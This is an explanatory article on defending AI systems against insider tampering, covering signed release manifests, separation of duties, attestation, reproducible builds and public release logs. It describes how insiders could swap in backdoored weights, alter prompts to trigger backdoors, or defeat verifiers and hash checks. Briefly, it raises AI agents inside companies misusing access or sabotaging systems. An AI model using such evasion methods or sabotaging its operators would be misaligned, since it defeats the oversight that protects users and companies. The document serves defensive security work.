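# Controls against insider tampering with AI systems: release hashes, separation of duties, operator identity and hash-chained audit logs

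## What an insider can change in an AI system, and the four controls

Insider tampering is the secret or unauthorised alteration of a system by someone who already has legitimate access to it. Information security treats it as an attack on integrity, one of the three properties the field traditionally protects, along with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the service stays up). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden changes to the most advanced models, argues that integrity has had the least attention of the three for AI systems. Companies work to avoid outages because outages cost them revenue, and the research institute RAND has published a detailed framework against model theft. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity.

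In a chatbot, code passes the user's message to the model and returns the answer. The model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, hold what it learned in training. A policy text steers the model in ordinary language. It includes the system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation, and the rules on what to refuse. The system also includes the training data for the next version and logs of who changed what and when.

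An insider may be able to alter any of these, but some changes take far more effort than others. Giving the weights a new behaviour requires a training run and some skill. Changing the policy text requires only a text editor, and the model's answers can shift within minutes, as xAI found in May 2025 after an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. Altering the logs removes evidence of tampering but doesn't change how the chatbot behaves.

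### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person, or an AI agent acting inside the organisation, whose legitimate access can be used to tamper with the system. Because the definition depends on access rather than employment, it includes contractors and, for practical purposes, thieves with a working password.

Engineers are the clearest example of insiders who can tamper with an AI system. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the training pipeline, the data and the weights, and attract less notice than an executive would. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that an insider can plant a hidden trigger in a model or copy its weights without any elaborate intrusion. An outsider would have to break in before doing either.

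Administrators often write no code but control the systems it depends on. A storage administrator can replace a weights file without using the code repository. Whoever runs the log server can usually edit the log, and whoever manages accounts can create a new one with an engineer's access.

Executives rarely touch a weights file, but they have authority over the people and rules that guard it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders can often override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence the review that would examine it. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. None of these cases involved an AI model, so they support the general claim that unaccountable leaders can do great harm but provide little evidence of how often it will happen at AI companies. A rule that the chief executive can suspend constrains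 everyone except the chief executive, so some of the evidence has to be kept where the chief executive has no authority.

A person who steals credentials gets the victim's access rights, and a password check alone cannot tell the thief from the victim. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional example, set in late 2028. Intelligence officers phish several engineers at an AI company and study its data filters from the inside. They then slip poisoned text past the filters into a coding model's training data, and the company takes nine months to find out.

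AI agents are the newest insiders. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models used inside AI companies often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, weights, security controls and private code. They treat misbehaving agents and malicious employees separately because evidence about an employee's motives comes from security vetting, while evidence about an agent's comes from behavioural tests. The distinction matters less for access controls, because an agent that can merge code has the same right as an engineer who can, whether it misuses that right because of a fault in its training or because an employee told it to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Delaney and colleagues cite, also asks its signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models.

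Banerjee and Aarne put poisoned training data first among the attacks such insiders would attempt, and think crude edits to the weights are easy to spot. Weights set to zero are visible, and random noise raises the model's error above the figures recorded for earlier checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. That comparison depends on an accurate record, which an insider may also be able to edit. They worry more about a model swap than about crude edits. In a model swap, the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it. They also mention a system prompt swap, in which the new prompt contains the phrase that activates a backdoor already present in the weights. Because the weights file is still exactly the one the company released, checking the weights alone would not reveal the swap.

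Their proposed defences include checking the weights in service against reference hashes, requiring several people to authorise a deployment, and logging who approved it. They concede that many of their security measures slow engineers down, which keeps companies from adopting them.

It is hard to say how often insiders tamper with AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders "moderately likely" to attempt an integrity attack, but less likely than states. They reason that criminal penalties deter insiders, while legitimate access makes success easier. The deterrent is legally uncertain, since to their knowledge no US court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted. Of the four insider incidents that Reese and colleagues describe, three are alleged thefts, from Tesla, Google and Yahoo, and one, the ByteDance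 case, is sabotage.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company said its commercial operations and large language models were not harmed (BBC News, *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, 2024). In November ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

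Wang and Jin describe an internal ByteDance memo of 5 November 2024, which accused the intern of tampering with code between June and July because he was dissatisfied with the allocation of resources, and of significantly disrupting a research project's model training. Social media posts went much further, citing 8,000 graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars, figures that ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated". Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, traced a figure of $10 million to such posts, although the article's headline presented it as fact.

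Two years later, part of the matter is settled. A court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's review of the ruling. The award is a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance sought, and breach of contract is a narrower finding than sabotage. He has admitted that he shut down another intern's program and that this was wrong, though he says he did it to free computing power for other researchers. The dismissal, the award and one unauthorised shutdown are therefore well established. The two months of code tampering remain ByteDance's allegation, and the two accounts of his motive differ.

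Unnamed ByteDance insiders told 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) that the intern had at first repeatedly denied the attack, blamed other interns and gone to the police to complain of a false rumour. These insiders speak for one side of a lawsuit, but a company must be able to answer such a denial, and it can do so only with records that the suspect could not have altered.

### Preventing, detecting and attributing a change

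Another Beijing case, which ended in a criminal conviction, illustrates the different things a control can do. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2024 a technology company moved one of its AI departments from an old server cluster to a new one, and told the staff three times that the department would lose its rights on the old machines. On 3 September an engineer from that department logged in to the old cluster with his old account and password. He used the highest administrator rights to force-delete another department's files, then went home.

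Prevention would have meant closing the old account, or at least removing its permission to delete. The company had announced the end of access, but the password still worked. Detection took 17 hours, and by the time maintenance staff noticed a problem and stopped the command, 89 terabytes had been deleted. Attribution seems to have been easy, since the later dispute was about his reasons. He said he had thought the data useless. Prosecutors found messages in which he had promised the company's computing power to an acquaintance, and concluded that he was clearing space for the acquaintance's model. He was sentenced to five years and ten months, and lost his appeal.

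A control prevents a change if the insider cannot make it without someone else's help. It detects a change if someone can discover that it happened, which requires a trustworthy record of the system's correct state and a person or program that compares the system with that record. It attributes a change if it links the act to a particular person with enough evidence to withstand a denial. A control can do one of these and fail at the others. For example, a changed hash shows that a weights file differs from the approved one but does not show who replaced it. A perfect login record may identify who made a change, even though nobody has noticed the change itself.

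Delaney and colleagues sort insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Prevention removes opportunity, while detection and attribution mostly reduce motive by making insiders expect to be caught. That expectation deters an employee with a career to lose, but it does much less to deter a foreign recruit who plans to leave the country soon, and it can't be relied on to deter an AI agent. Detection is still useful in those cases because it lets the company restore the correct files.

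### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

The controls rest on a few cryptographic tools, which differ in what they prove and to whom.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore hash a weights file of several hundred gigabytes, keep the 64 characters, and check years later whether even a single bit has changed.

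An insider who writes a file can defeat its hash with less work than an outsider who wants to replace it. The outsider must find a second file that matches the existing file's hash, which takes about 2ⁿ attempts by brute force if the hash has *n* bits. The insider can prepare two versions with the same hash, a harmless one for the reviewer and a harmful one to swap in afterwards, which takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone can compute. For the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, researchers have found shortcuts and produced real pairs of matching files, so neither is fit for release hashes.

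A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged only if the reference hash came from a place the tamperer could not reach. Anyone can compute a hash, so an insider who replaces the weights will also replace a hash stored in the same folder.

A keyed hash, or message authentication code (MAC), combines a secret key *k* with a message *m* to compute a tag, MAC(*k*, *m*). Nobody can produce the right tag for an altered message without the key. The checker needs the same key, because checking means recomputing the tag and comparing the two. Only people who share the key can therefore verify a tag, and a valid tag shows them only that one of them made it. This makes a MAC weak evidence in a dispute between them, and worthless against an administrator who holds the key and can compute a new tag for an altered record.

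Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a public key, which can only check them. A valid signature shows anyone, including an outside auditor or a judge, that someone with the private key signed exactly that data. It does not show that the key's owner used it, or that the signed file was harmless. The checker also has to know whose public key it is, and in most companies that information comes from whoever administers the accounts.

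### A chatbot and four employees

Suppose a company runs a chatbot from code, a policy text and a file of model weights. Ana writes the changes. Ben reviews them and can also deploy (put a new version into service). Cho can deploy too, and runs the audit log. Dev administers everyone's accounts. The policy text contains the sentence "Never give out a customer's address", and one of the four wants to remove it secretly.

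| Insider | Rights | A way to remove the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Writes code and policy text | Deletes it in the middle of a long, dull edit and hopes that Ben skims |
| Ben | Reviews and deploys | Deploys a policy text of his own that Ana never wrote |
| Cho | Deploys and runs the log | Deploys an altered text, then deletes the log entry |
| Dev | Administers accounts | Resets Ben's password, deploys as Ben, and leaves Ben's name in the log |

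An executive could tamper with the system by ordering any of these insiders to do it. Someone who steals an insider's password can make the changes listed in that insider's row of the table, and so can an AI agent working under the insider's account.

Four controls address these moves, and each depends on another. Hashing the release produces a manifest, a signed list of every file with its hash, which anyone can use to check what is running. This depends on separation of duties, because a person who can both alter a file and sign a new manifest can always make the two match. Separation of duties stops any one person from both writing a change and putting it into service. It depends on operator identity, because otherwise Dev could use two accounts to pass for two people. Operator identity ties each action to an authenticated person. It depends on the audit log, because without a lasting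 record of the login, nobody could disprove a denial a month later. In the hash-chained audit log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it, which makes later edits visible. The log depends on separation of duties, because Cho can recompute the whole chain unless somebody else keeps a copy of its latest hash.

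## Hashing the release and checking it where it runs

A manifest protects only the files it lists, so the procedure starts with an inventory of everything that can change the chatbot's answers, including items few people consider part of the model.

| Item | In the example chatbot | What an insider could do if the manifest omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that passes messages to the model | Skip the policy text for chosen users |
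| Dependencies | Outside libraries, each in an exact version | Substitute an altered library under the same name |
| Model files | Weights, settings, and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model reads | Swap in a model with a backdoor |
| Policy text | "Never give out a customer's address" | Delete the sentence |
| Prompt template | Fixed wording with gaps for other text | Remove the gap that holds the policy text |
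| Template variables | The text that fills the gaps | Add a sentence that contradicts the policy |
| Feature flags | Switches that change behaviour without a new release | Turn off the filter on outgoing answers |

One manifest should cover the whole inventory. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that signing each file separately can cause "integrity drift" and leave the user with many checks to run. Ben could pair this month's weights with last year's policy text, and each file would still pass its own check. A signature over the complete list is valid for only one combination of files.

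### Fixing the exact bytes

Two files that look identical on a screen can have different hashes, because a hash depends on the exact bytes in a file. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but if the invisible character that ends a line on Linux is added, the hash begins 5891b5b5. Windows ends a line with two characters instead of one, and Git, the usual tool for storing code, can convert between the two formats as it copies files to a new machine. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, allows "é" to be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. In JSON, a common format for settings, the order of the entries has no meaning, so two programs can write the same settings in different orders.

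If the build machine and the server differ on any of this, an untampered release fails its check. After a few false alarms, staff learn to override the check, and they may then override a real alarm.

The simplest remedy is to set line endings, Unicode form and key order once, at build time, and prevent later programs from rewriting the files. Settings that a database stores and reassembles need a canonical form instead, one agreed way of writing each value. The internet specification RFC 8785 defines one for JSON that sorts the keys, drops optional spaces and fixes how numbers are written.

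Canonical forms create a risk if the verifier tidies the text before hashing it but the model receives the untidied version. An insider can then change anything the tidying removes without changing the hash. Extra spaces or a different Unicode form can alter how the tokenizer divides a sentence, which may change the model's answer. Duplicate JSON keys are worse because the verifier could approve a setting that the server never uses. If a file sets "filter" to true and later to false, one program may take the first value and another the last. The verifier should reject duplicate keys, and the server should run on exactly the bytes that the verifier hashed.

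### Building and signing the manifest

The build program computes a SHA-256 hash for each file and writes a list pairing each file's path with its hash. If the list left out the paths, Cho could rename an approved draft of the policy text as the live one without changing the set of hashes. The program should also add a version number and an expiry date, put the list into canonical form, and pass it to whoever holds the signing key. Ana, who wrote the changes, shouldn't hold that key. A hash of the finished list, often called the root hash, can then identify the whole release.

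*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation that companies can use for this. An OMS signature file contains a list of files with their hashes and one signature over the entire list. The signature file is separate from the model, so companies can sign the weights without repackaging them. The signer can use a company certificate, a bare key pair, or Sigstore, an open-source service that issues a certificate valid for a few minutes to someone who logs in with an existing account. With Sigstore, the signer doesn't have to keep a long-lived key that someone could steal.

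NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue in this format since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. However, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the October 2025 version, still classes the software as alpha. The format was also built around model files, so a company has to add its policy text and feature flags to the signed list itself. If it signs only the model files, the policy text and flags are left unprotected.

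### Keeping the reference out of reach

A hash in the same folder as the weights detects accidents, such as a damaged disk or an interrupted copy, but it doesn't protect against Cho, who can replace both. Web applications have the same problem. A browser can check a script from another server against a hash in the web page, but Meißner, Kargl and Erb (2021), in *WAIT*, point out that a web application can't prove its own integrity this way, because the same server supplies both the script and the page containing the hash.

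A signed manifest can safely be stored beside the weights, because Cho can't produce a valid signature for a new list. The public key used to check the signature must then be protected, so it should reach the server by a route that Cho doesn't control, for example inside a verifier that another team builds and installs. Cho could still delete the manifest, so the verifier has to treat a missing signature as a failure. In the WAIT design, the browser records which applications had protection on earlier visits, so an attacker can't avoid the check by removing the protection.

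### Comparing at build, deployment, loading and while running

Each comparison covers a different stretch of the release's life.

| When | What the program compares | What the check adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The new files with a second, independent build | Finds a build machine that altered the program | Changes after the build |
| Deployment | The files on the server with the signed manifest | Finds changes in storage and in transit | Changes on the server after copying |
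| Loading | The bytes entering memory with the manifest | Finds changes since deployment, perhaps months earlier | Changes in memory |
| Running | Files and settings in service with the manifest, at intervals | Finds later edits, altered flags and servers started by an unofficial route | Changes made and undone between checks |

The Coalition for Secure AI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends a second signature at publication, and asks users to verify the signatures after download and again just before loading. Banerjee and Aarne propose repeating the hash check periodically while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, so that the server's own administrators can't interfere with the result.

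A failed comparison needs a planned response. If it fails before loading, the server should refuse to start. The choice is harder once the server is running, because shutting it down cuts off customers, and an insider could deliberately cause an outage by altering a single byte. A reasonable compromise is to move traffic to servers that pass and keep the failed one intact for investigators. Each result should also go to the audit log, where an investigator can compare it with the recorded deployments.

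### The cost of checking large weights

Hashing a policy text takes no noticeable time, but hashing model weights takes longer. If the weights occupy 1 TB and one machine can read and hash 2 GB per second, a complete check takes 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. If fifty machines divide the weights evenly, each hashes 20 GB and finishes in 10 seconds, provided it can read its share at full speed. If all fifty read from one storage system, that system has to deliver 100 GB per second.

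Machines can't split the work of computing a single SHA-256 hash, because each step needs the result of the previous one. To divide the work, the manifest has to list a hash for each file or, if a file is very large, for each part of it. The Coalition for Secure AI describes both arrangements, and Sigstore's package supports them. Separate hashes also let users check only the files they need.

The server has to read the weights when it loads them, so hashing them at the same time adds little delay if the processor can keep up with the disk. Periodic checks require extra reads. A full check takes 500 seconds, so running one every hour would use 14 per cent of one machine's reading capacity, while running one daily would use 0.6 per cent.

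Checking one of the fifty parts at a time takes less computation than checking them all at once. If the program picks a part at random each time, each check has a 98 per cent chance of missing a single altered part, and the chance that 35 checks all miss it is still about one half (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Shuffling all fifty parts and checking each in turn is better, because it finds any alteration that lasts through the round. The order should be secret and change each round, since an insider who knew it could restore a part just before its turn.

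### What a match proves

A matching hash proves that the file in use is the one somebody approved, but not that the file is safe. If Ana trains a backdoor into the weights before release, the manifest will contain the hash of the backdoored weights, and every later comparison will succeed.

The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on training and testing. *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, from the Linux kernel documentation, describes a feature that blocks any program that doesn't meet a signed policy. The feature's threat model explicitly excludes malicious authorised developers who have a signing certificate.

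A valid signature should therefore be only one of several conditions for deployment. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a rule banning models in the pickle format, a Python file type that can run hidden commands when a program opens it. A company can refuse such a file even if its signature is valid.

If someone discovers a backdoor after a release, the company can still use the hash to find every server that ran those exact weights and the earliest release that contained them.

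### Items missing from the manifest

When a prompt is built from a template, every hash in the manifest can match even though the prompt has changed. Suppose the company's template reads "You answer questions for {company}. {rules} {notices}", and the manifest covers the template and the rules. The notices come from a database so that staff can warn customers about late deliveries. Someone with access to the database adds the notice "Customers' addresses are public this week." The hashes of the template and the rules still match, but the model receives a sentence that contradicts its policy.

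When a company publishes its templates without the variables, readers likewise can confirm the fixed wording but can't tell what text the model received.

Any value that stays the same between releases should go into the manifest. Dates and customer names change too often, so the manifest can instead hold rules for them, such as requiring that the date field contain a date and that the name be short and come from the account record. Even a short name can contain an instruction, so the server should also record a hash of the complete prompt after filling in the template. The prompt differs in every conversation, so there is no approved hash to compare this one with, but an investigator who has the template and the recorded values can rebuild the prompt and check whether its hash matches the recorded one.

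Software settings can leave other gaps. Sigstore's package ignores Git's own files by default, which is sensible as long as the server never reads them. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option that makes verification ignore files in the model's folder that the manifest doesn't list. This is convenient where programs leave temporary files, but risky if the server loads whatever it finds in the folder. A verifier for a production system should refuse unlisted files.

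Feature flags complicate release hashing because companies use them to change a system without making a new release. The security guide for Apple's cloud AI service has an appendix on the programs that read settings an operator can update while the system runs, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas tracks. Any company can draw up a similar list of its own programs. Flags that affect refusals, filters or the choice of model should then change only through a new signed manifest, which can leave out cosmetic flags such as the one that sets a button's colour.

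### Changes between the check and the use

If a verifier takes 500 seconds to hash the weights, an insider has 500 seconds in which to tamper with them. Cho can wait until the check succeeds, replace the file before the server opens it, and restore the original once the server has loaded the altered copy. The file on disk is correct before and after the swap. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. It can also happen with a small policy text, though the interval is shorter.

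Shortening the interval makes the attack harder, but the remedy is to check the same bytes the server uses. The server can copy the file into memory that Cho can't write to, hash that copy, and then load it without reading the disk again.

Linux offers another remedy for files too large to copy first. Its dm-verity feature protects a whole storage device, and fs-verity protects individual files. Both keep a tree of hashes, built by hashing small blocks of data and then hashing groups of those hashes until a single root hash covers everything. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that block against the tree. If Cho altered a block after the first check, the block fails this one when the server reads it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, nobody can turn either feature off once it is in place.

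Weights in the memory of a graphics processor are harder to check. The server usually divides them among several processors and may store them at lower precision, so the bytes in memory no longer match the manifest. To check them there, a company needs an additional set of reference hashes for each arrangement. Otherwise, it can regularly restart its servers from verified files, which limits how long an alteration in memory can last.

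The most extreme option is to build the weights into a chip's metal, which would make it impossible to swap them. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as possible in theory but unlikely to suit an industry that changes its models so often.

### Old releases with valid signatures

A release's signature stays valid after the company publishes a newer release. If the company added the sentence about addresses in April, the March release lacks that sentence but still has a valid signature. Cho can deploy the March release, and every hash will match.

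Version numbers prevent this if the server rejects older releases. Linux's IPE feature applies this rule to its own policies. An update must have a higher version number than the policy it replaces, and the kernel rejects an older one with an error. The server must store the highest version number it has accepted where Cho can't reset it. A newly installed server has no stored number, so it should get the current one from a separate service before it loads anything.

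An insider can also keep a server on an old version by blocking updates. Hof and Carle (2017) discuss this as a freeze attack in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, where users keep receiving an outdated version with known weaknesses. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, limits the damage by giving its signed list of packages a two-week lifetime, after which users' machines should reject it.

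In the WAIT design, the log that records releases can also attach an expiry date to each one and reject the next release until that date passes, so only one version is valid at a time. However, an urgent repair may have to wait for the faulty version to expire. Short lifetimes reduce the wait but require frequent renewals.

Sometimes a company has a good reason to return to an earlier release, for example when the new one is broken. It can sign the old files again under a higher version number, and the return then needs the same approval as any other release.

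### Scripts that kernel checks do not see

Operating systems can refuse to run an unapproved program, but their checks cover less than an AI company needs. When someone starts a Python script, the kernel checks the Python interpreter but not the script, which Python reads as a text file. The Linux kernel documentation lists this as a known limitation of Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE). The check also misses code that a program generates in memory as it runs.

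Both limitations matter for a chatbot, because much of the software around AI models is written in Python, and programs that run models often generate code for the graphics processor when they start. The kernel's check also doesn't cover the policy text, because no processor executes it. An insider could therefore change how the chatbot behaves without altering any compiled program.

Newer versions of Linux can check a script before an interpreter such as Python runs it, but only if the interpreter requests the check, which existing interpreters don't do automatically. A company should therefore make its serving program check the hashes of the scripts and policy text against the manifest, and store those files on a device that dm-verity protects. Storage protection alone doesn't stop someone from running a different script from another folder, so the company also has to restrict who can start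 programs on the server.

IPE's documentation recommends it for fixed-purpose machines whose owner installs all the software. A server that only runs one chatbot nearly fits that description, unlike a researcher's workstation, where the software changes every day.

### A replaced verifier and attestation

An administrator who controls the server can replace the verifier with a program that always reports a match. A suitably privileged administrator can also bypass IPE without replacing it, by switching it to permissive mode while the machine is running. This mode, intended for testing, records violations without blocking them. The kernel logs the switch, but the log entry helps only if someone other than that administrator receives it.

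The remedy is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded.

1. When the machine starts, code fixed in the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the program that serves the chatbot.
2. A security chip combines each new hash *h* with the value *R* already in its register, replacing *R* with SHA-256(*R* followed by *h*). Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice.
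3. A checker on another machine sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with *R*, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an insider from replaying a statement made before the tampering.
4. The checker computes the value that *R* should have from the approved hashes, and compares.

If Cho replaces the verifier, the software that starts before the verifier will hash the replacement, and the final value of *R* will be wrong. Cho can't correct *R* afterwards. This check works only if someone other than Cho runs the checker and keeps the approved values.

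The company can build the manifest's public key into the serving program, which then loads only weights that match the manifest. The attestation covers the serving program, including this check, so the chip doesn't need to hash a terabyte of weights itself.

Encryption can enforce the comparison. The company stores the weights encrypted and sends the decryption key only to machines with a correct attestation. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes weights that the system decrypts only inside such a protected environment, mainly to prevent theft. The same arrangement keeps altered software from running the real model.

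Attestation does not protect a running machine from attacks on its memory. IPE likewise does not cover attacks on the kernel, which require other defences. Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, whose insiders could misuse its keys.

### A compromised build system

A build machine can add a backdoor to a program even when the source code is clean and carefully reviewed, and the program can still carry a valid signature. Few of the people who can read the source code will ever inspect the compiled program. In the SolarWinds attack, uncovered in 2020, intruders altered software during the build, and the company then signed and distributed it.

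Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a more troubling version in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. In his example, a compiler recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to the new compiler. After one such build, the attacker can delete every trace from the source. Anyone who recompiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler.

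Reproducible builds make the ordinary version of this attack detectable. A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. To achieve this, developers must fix tool versions and remove details that vary, such as the time of the build. Someone on another machine can then repeat the build and compare hashes. The example company could have Ben run one build and an outside contractor run the other, and release only if the hashes match.

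Hof and Carle built this check into a design for Debian. It records the source of every package in a public log, so that independent monitors can rebuild the package. If the result differs from the distributed program, the organisation that built the distributed program is responsible. If a backdoor is in the source, the signature on the source identifies the maintainer who submitted it. They tested the design by replaying more than 3,000 Debian updates from two years, and found many irregularities and a substantial number of bugs.

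Two builds will also match if both use Thompson's altered compiler. The second build therefore has to use tools of a different origin, which is expensive, and few companies will trace every tool to its origin.

Melara and Bowman (2021), in *Hardware-Enforced Integrity and Provenance for Distributed Code Deployments*, propose a different check, in which each build tool runs in a protected area of the processor and signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Independent organisations certify the tools, and the cloud provider checks the whole chain of signatures before running the program. This would expose a machine that substituted an unapproved tool, but it shifts trust to the certifiers. Melara and Bowman offer no measurements of how well the proposal works.

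### Public logs of releases

A dishonest insider with signing rights can sign a harmful release and send it to one customer without anyone else seeing it. The customer sees a valid signature. Hof and Carle call this a targeted backdoor.

A public log of releases makes such secrecy difficult. The developer must add the hash of each release to a list that anyone can read and that the operator can only add to. Users' software refuses any release that isn't on the list. The log's entries usually form a tree of hashes, so a user can confirm that a release is listed without downloading the whole log. For a log of a million entries, the user needs only about twenty hashes.

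An insider can still publish the harmful release and hope that nobody notices. Hof and Carle describe a "hidden version" attack in which the victim receives a harmful version 1.2.1, and everyone else receives a clean version 1.3.0 immediately afterwards. The harmful version stays in the log, but few people have a reason to look at it. Hof and Carle suggest releasing on a fixed schedule, or raising an alarm when two versions appear in quick succession.

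Meißner and colleagues designed WAIT, their log for web applications, mainly to protect against insiders who target individual users. They assume that secretly publishing a release is harder than secretly changing code, and they advise companies to have a review team approve and sign releases by hand. In 1,000 loads of a small test application, WAIT increased the average loading time from 415 to 702 milliseconds, though the delay affects only the first load. The method works only where every user receives the same code.

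Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log records each model signature and certificate, so a rogue insider can't release a model as the company's without leaving a trace. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't expect, and a company that never checks it gains little from it.

A company that does not want to publish its policy text can publish only the hash and reveal the text to an auditor later. An outsider who knows most of the text could guess the rest and test each guess against the hash, so the company should add a long random value to the file before hashing it and keep that value with the text.

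### Attested inference in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the best-known service to combine attestation with a public log. It handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and list it in an append-only log. A user's device sends data only to a server that can attest that it is running listed software. If an Apple engineer secretly changed the software on a server, devices would stop sending it requests.

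Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors. This made hardware trust more pressing, because Apple doesn't make the chips or run the buildings there. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that parts which could leak user data if compromised must attest through at least two independent vendors, so a dishonest insider at one manufacturer isn't enough to defeat the check. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. Google Cloud says that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that hosts the service so that outsiders can inspect it.

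Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a preview period in summer 2026, so its June announcement describes a partly unfinished design. It has promised to publish the programs for the new servers, as it did for the old ones. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple (2026) also published a report, covering the year to April 2026, in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined management's claims about the controls over the system that sets up the servers.

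Outsiders can't fully verify a release without checking how it was built. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that attestation helps only if someone can connect the attested hash with source code they have reviewed. It reports that neither Apple's nor Meta's private cloud had fully reproducible builds. Researchers can still reverse-engineer Apple's published programs, but this is slower than reading source code and more likely to miss a well-hidden change.

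Apple designed the service to protect users' data, so a company that copies it to prevent tampering has to adapt it. The components that Apple lists as open to verification include firmware, operating systems and application code. A chatbot company would also need to include the weights, policy text and variables. The developer would still have the power to approve releases, just as Apple retains complete control over which software its devices trust. An executive could therefore still order a harmful version, although the public log would keep a copy of it for others to find.

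### Weights during training

All of these comparisons need a finished file. During training, each step changes the weights slightly, and therefore the hash, and a run may take hundreds of thousands of steps. Nobody knows the correct hashes in advance, so even an honest run produces unexpected ones. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider integrity much harder to verify in training than in service.

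Repeating the run usually doesn't supply a reference, because the result is different. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In common computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Thousands of processors working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time. The difference is tiny, but later steps build on it, and the final hashes don't match.

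Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into deterministic training, which would let an auditor repeat a run and get exactly the same weights. The auditor would need the same code, data order, random starting values and, in practice, very similar hardware. Repeating a complete run could cost as much as the original, so an auditor would more plausibly repeat a few randomly chosen stretches.

Repeating part of the training requires a record of where that part started and ended. Banerjee and Aarne describe storing the weights before and after each step, along with the training data, random values and other details, but they expect storage to become a bottleneck. With 1 TB of weights and 100,000 steps, saving one copy per step would take 100 petabytes for the weights alone.

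Companies already save checkpoints at intervals as finished files. A training program can hash each checkpoint as it writes it, send the hash to a machine that the training team doesn't control, and check the file against that hash before resuming from it. This detects an insider's edits to a stored checkpoint, but not changes to the training data or code made before the program wrote the checkpoint. Hashing the data files and training code can catch some of those changes, as long as the company finalizes both before the run begins.

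## Separating those who write from those who deploy

A signed manifest is only as trustworthy as the approval behind it, which is why the company also needs separation of duties.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated this principle for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the right command.

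David Clark and David Wilson took the idea of separating duties from accounting. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they described how a company buys goods. Different employees authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so nobody acting alone can pay for goods that never arrived. Their basic rule for software was that a person who creates or certifies a procedure for changing records may not run it on live data.

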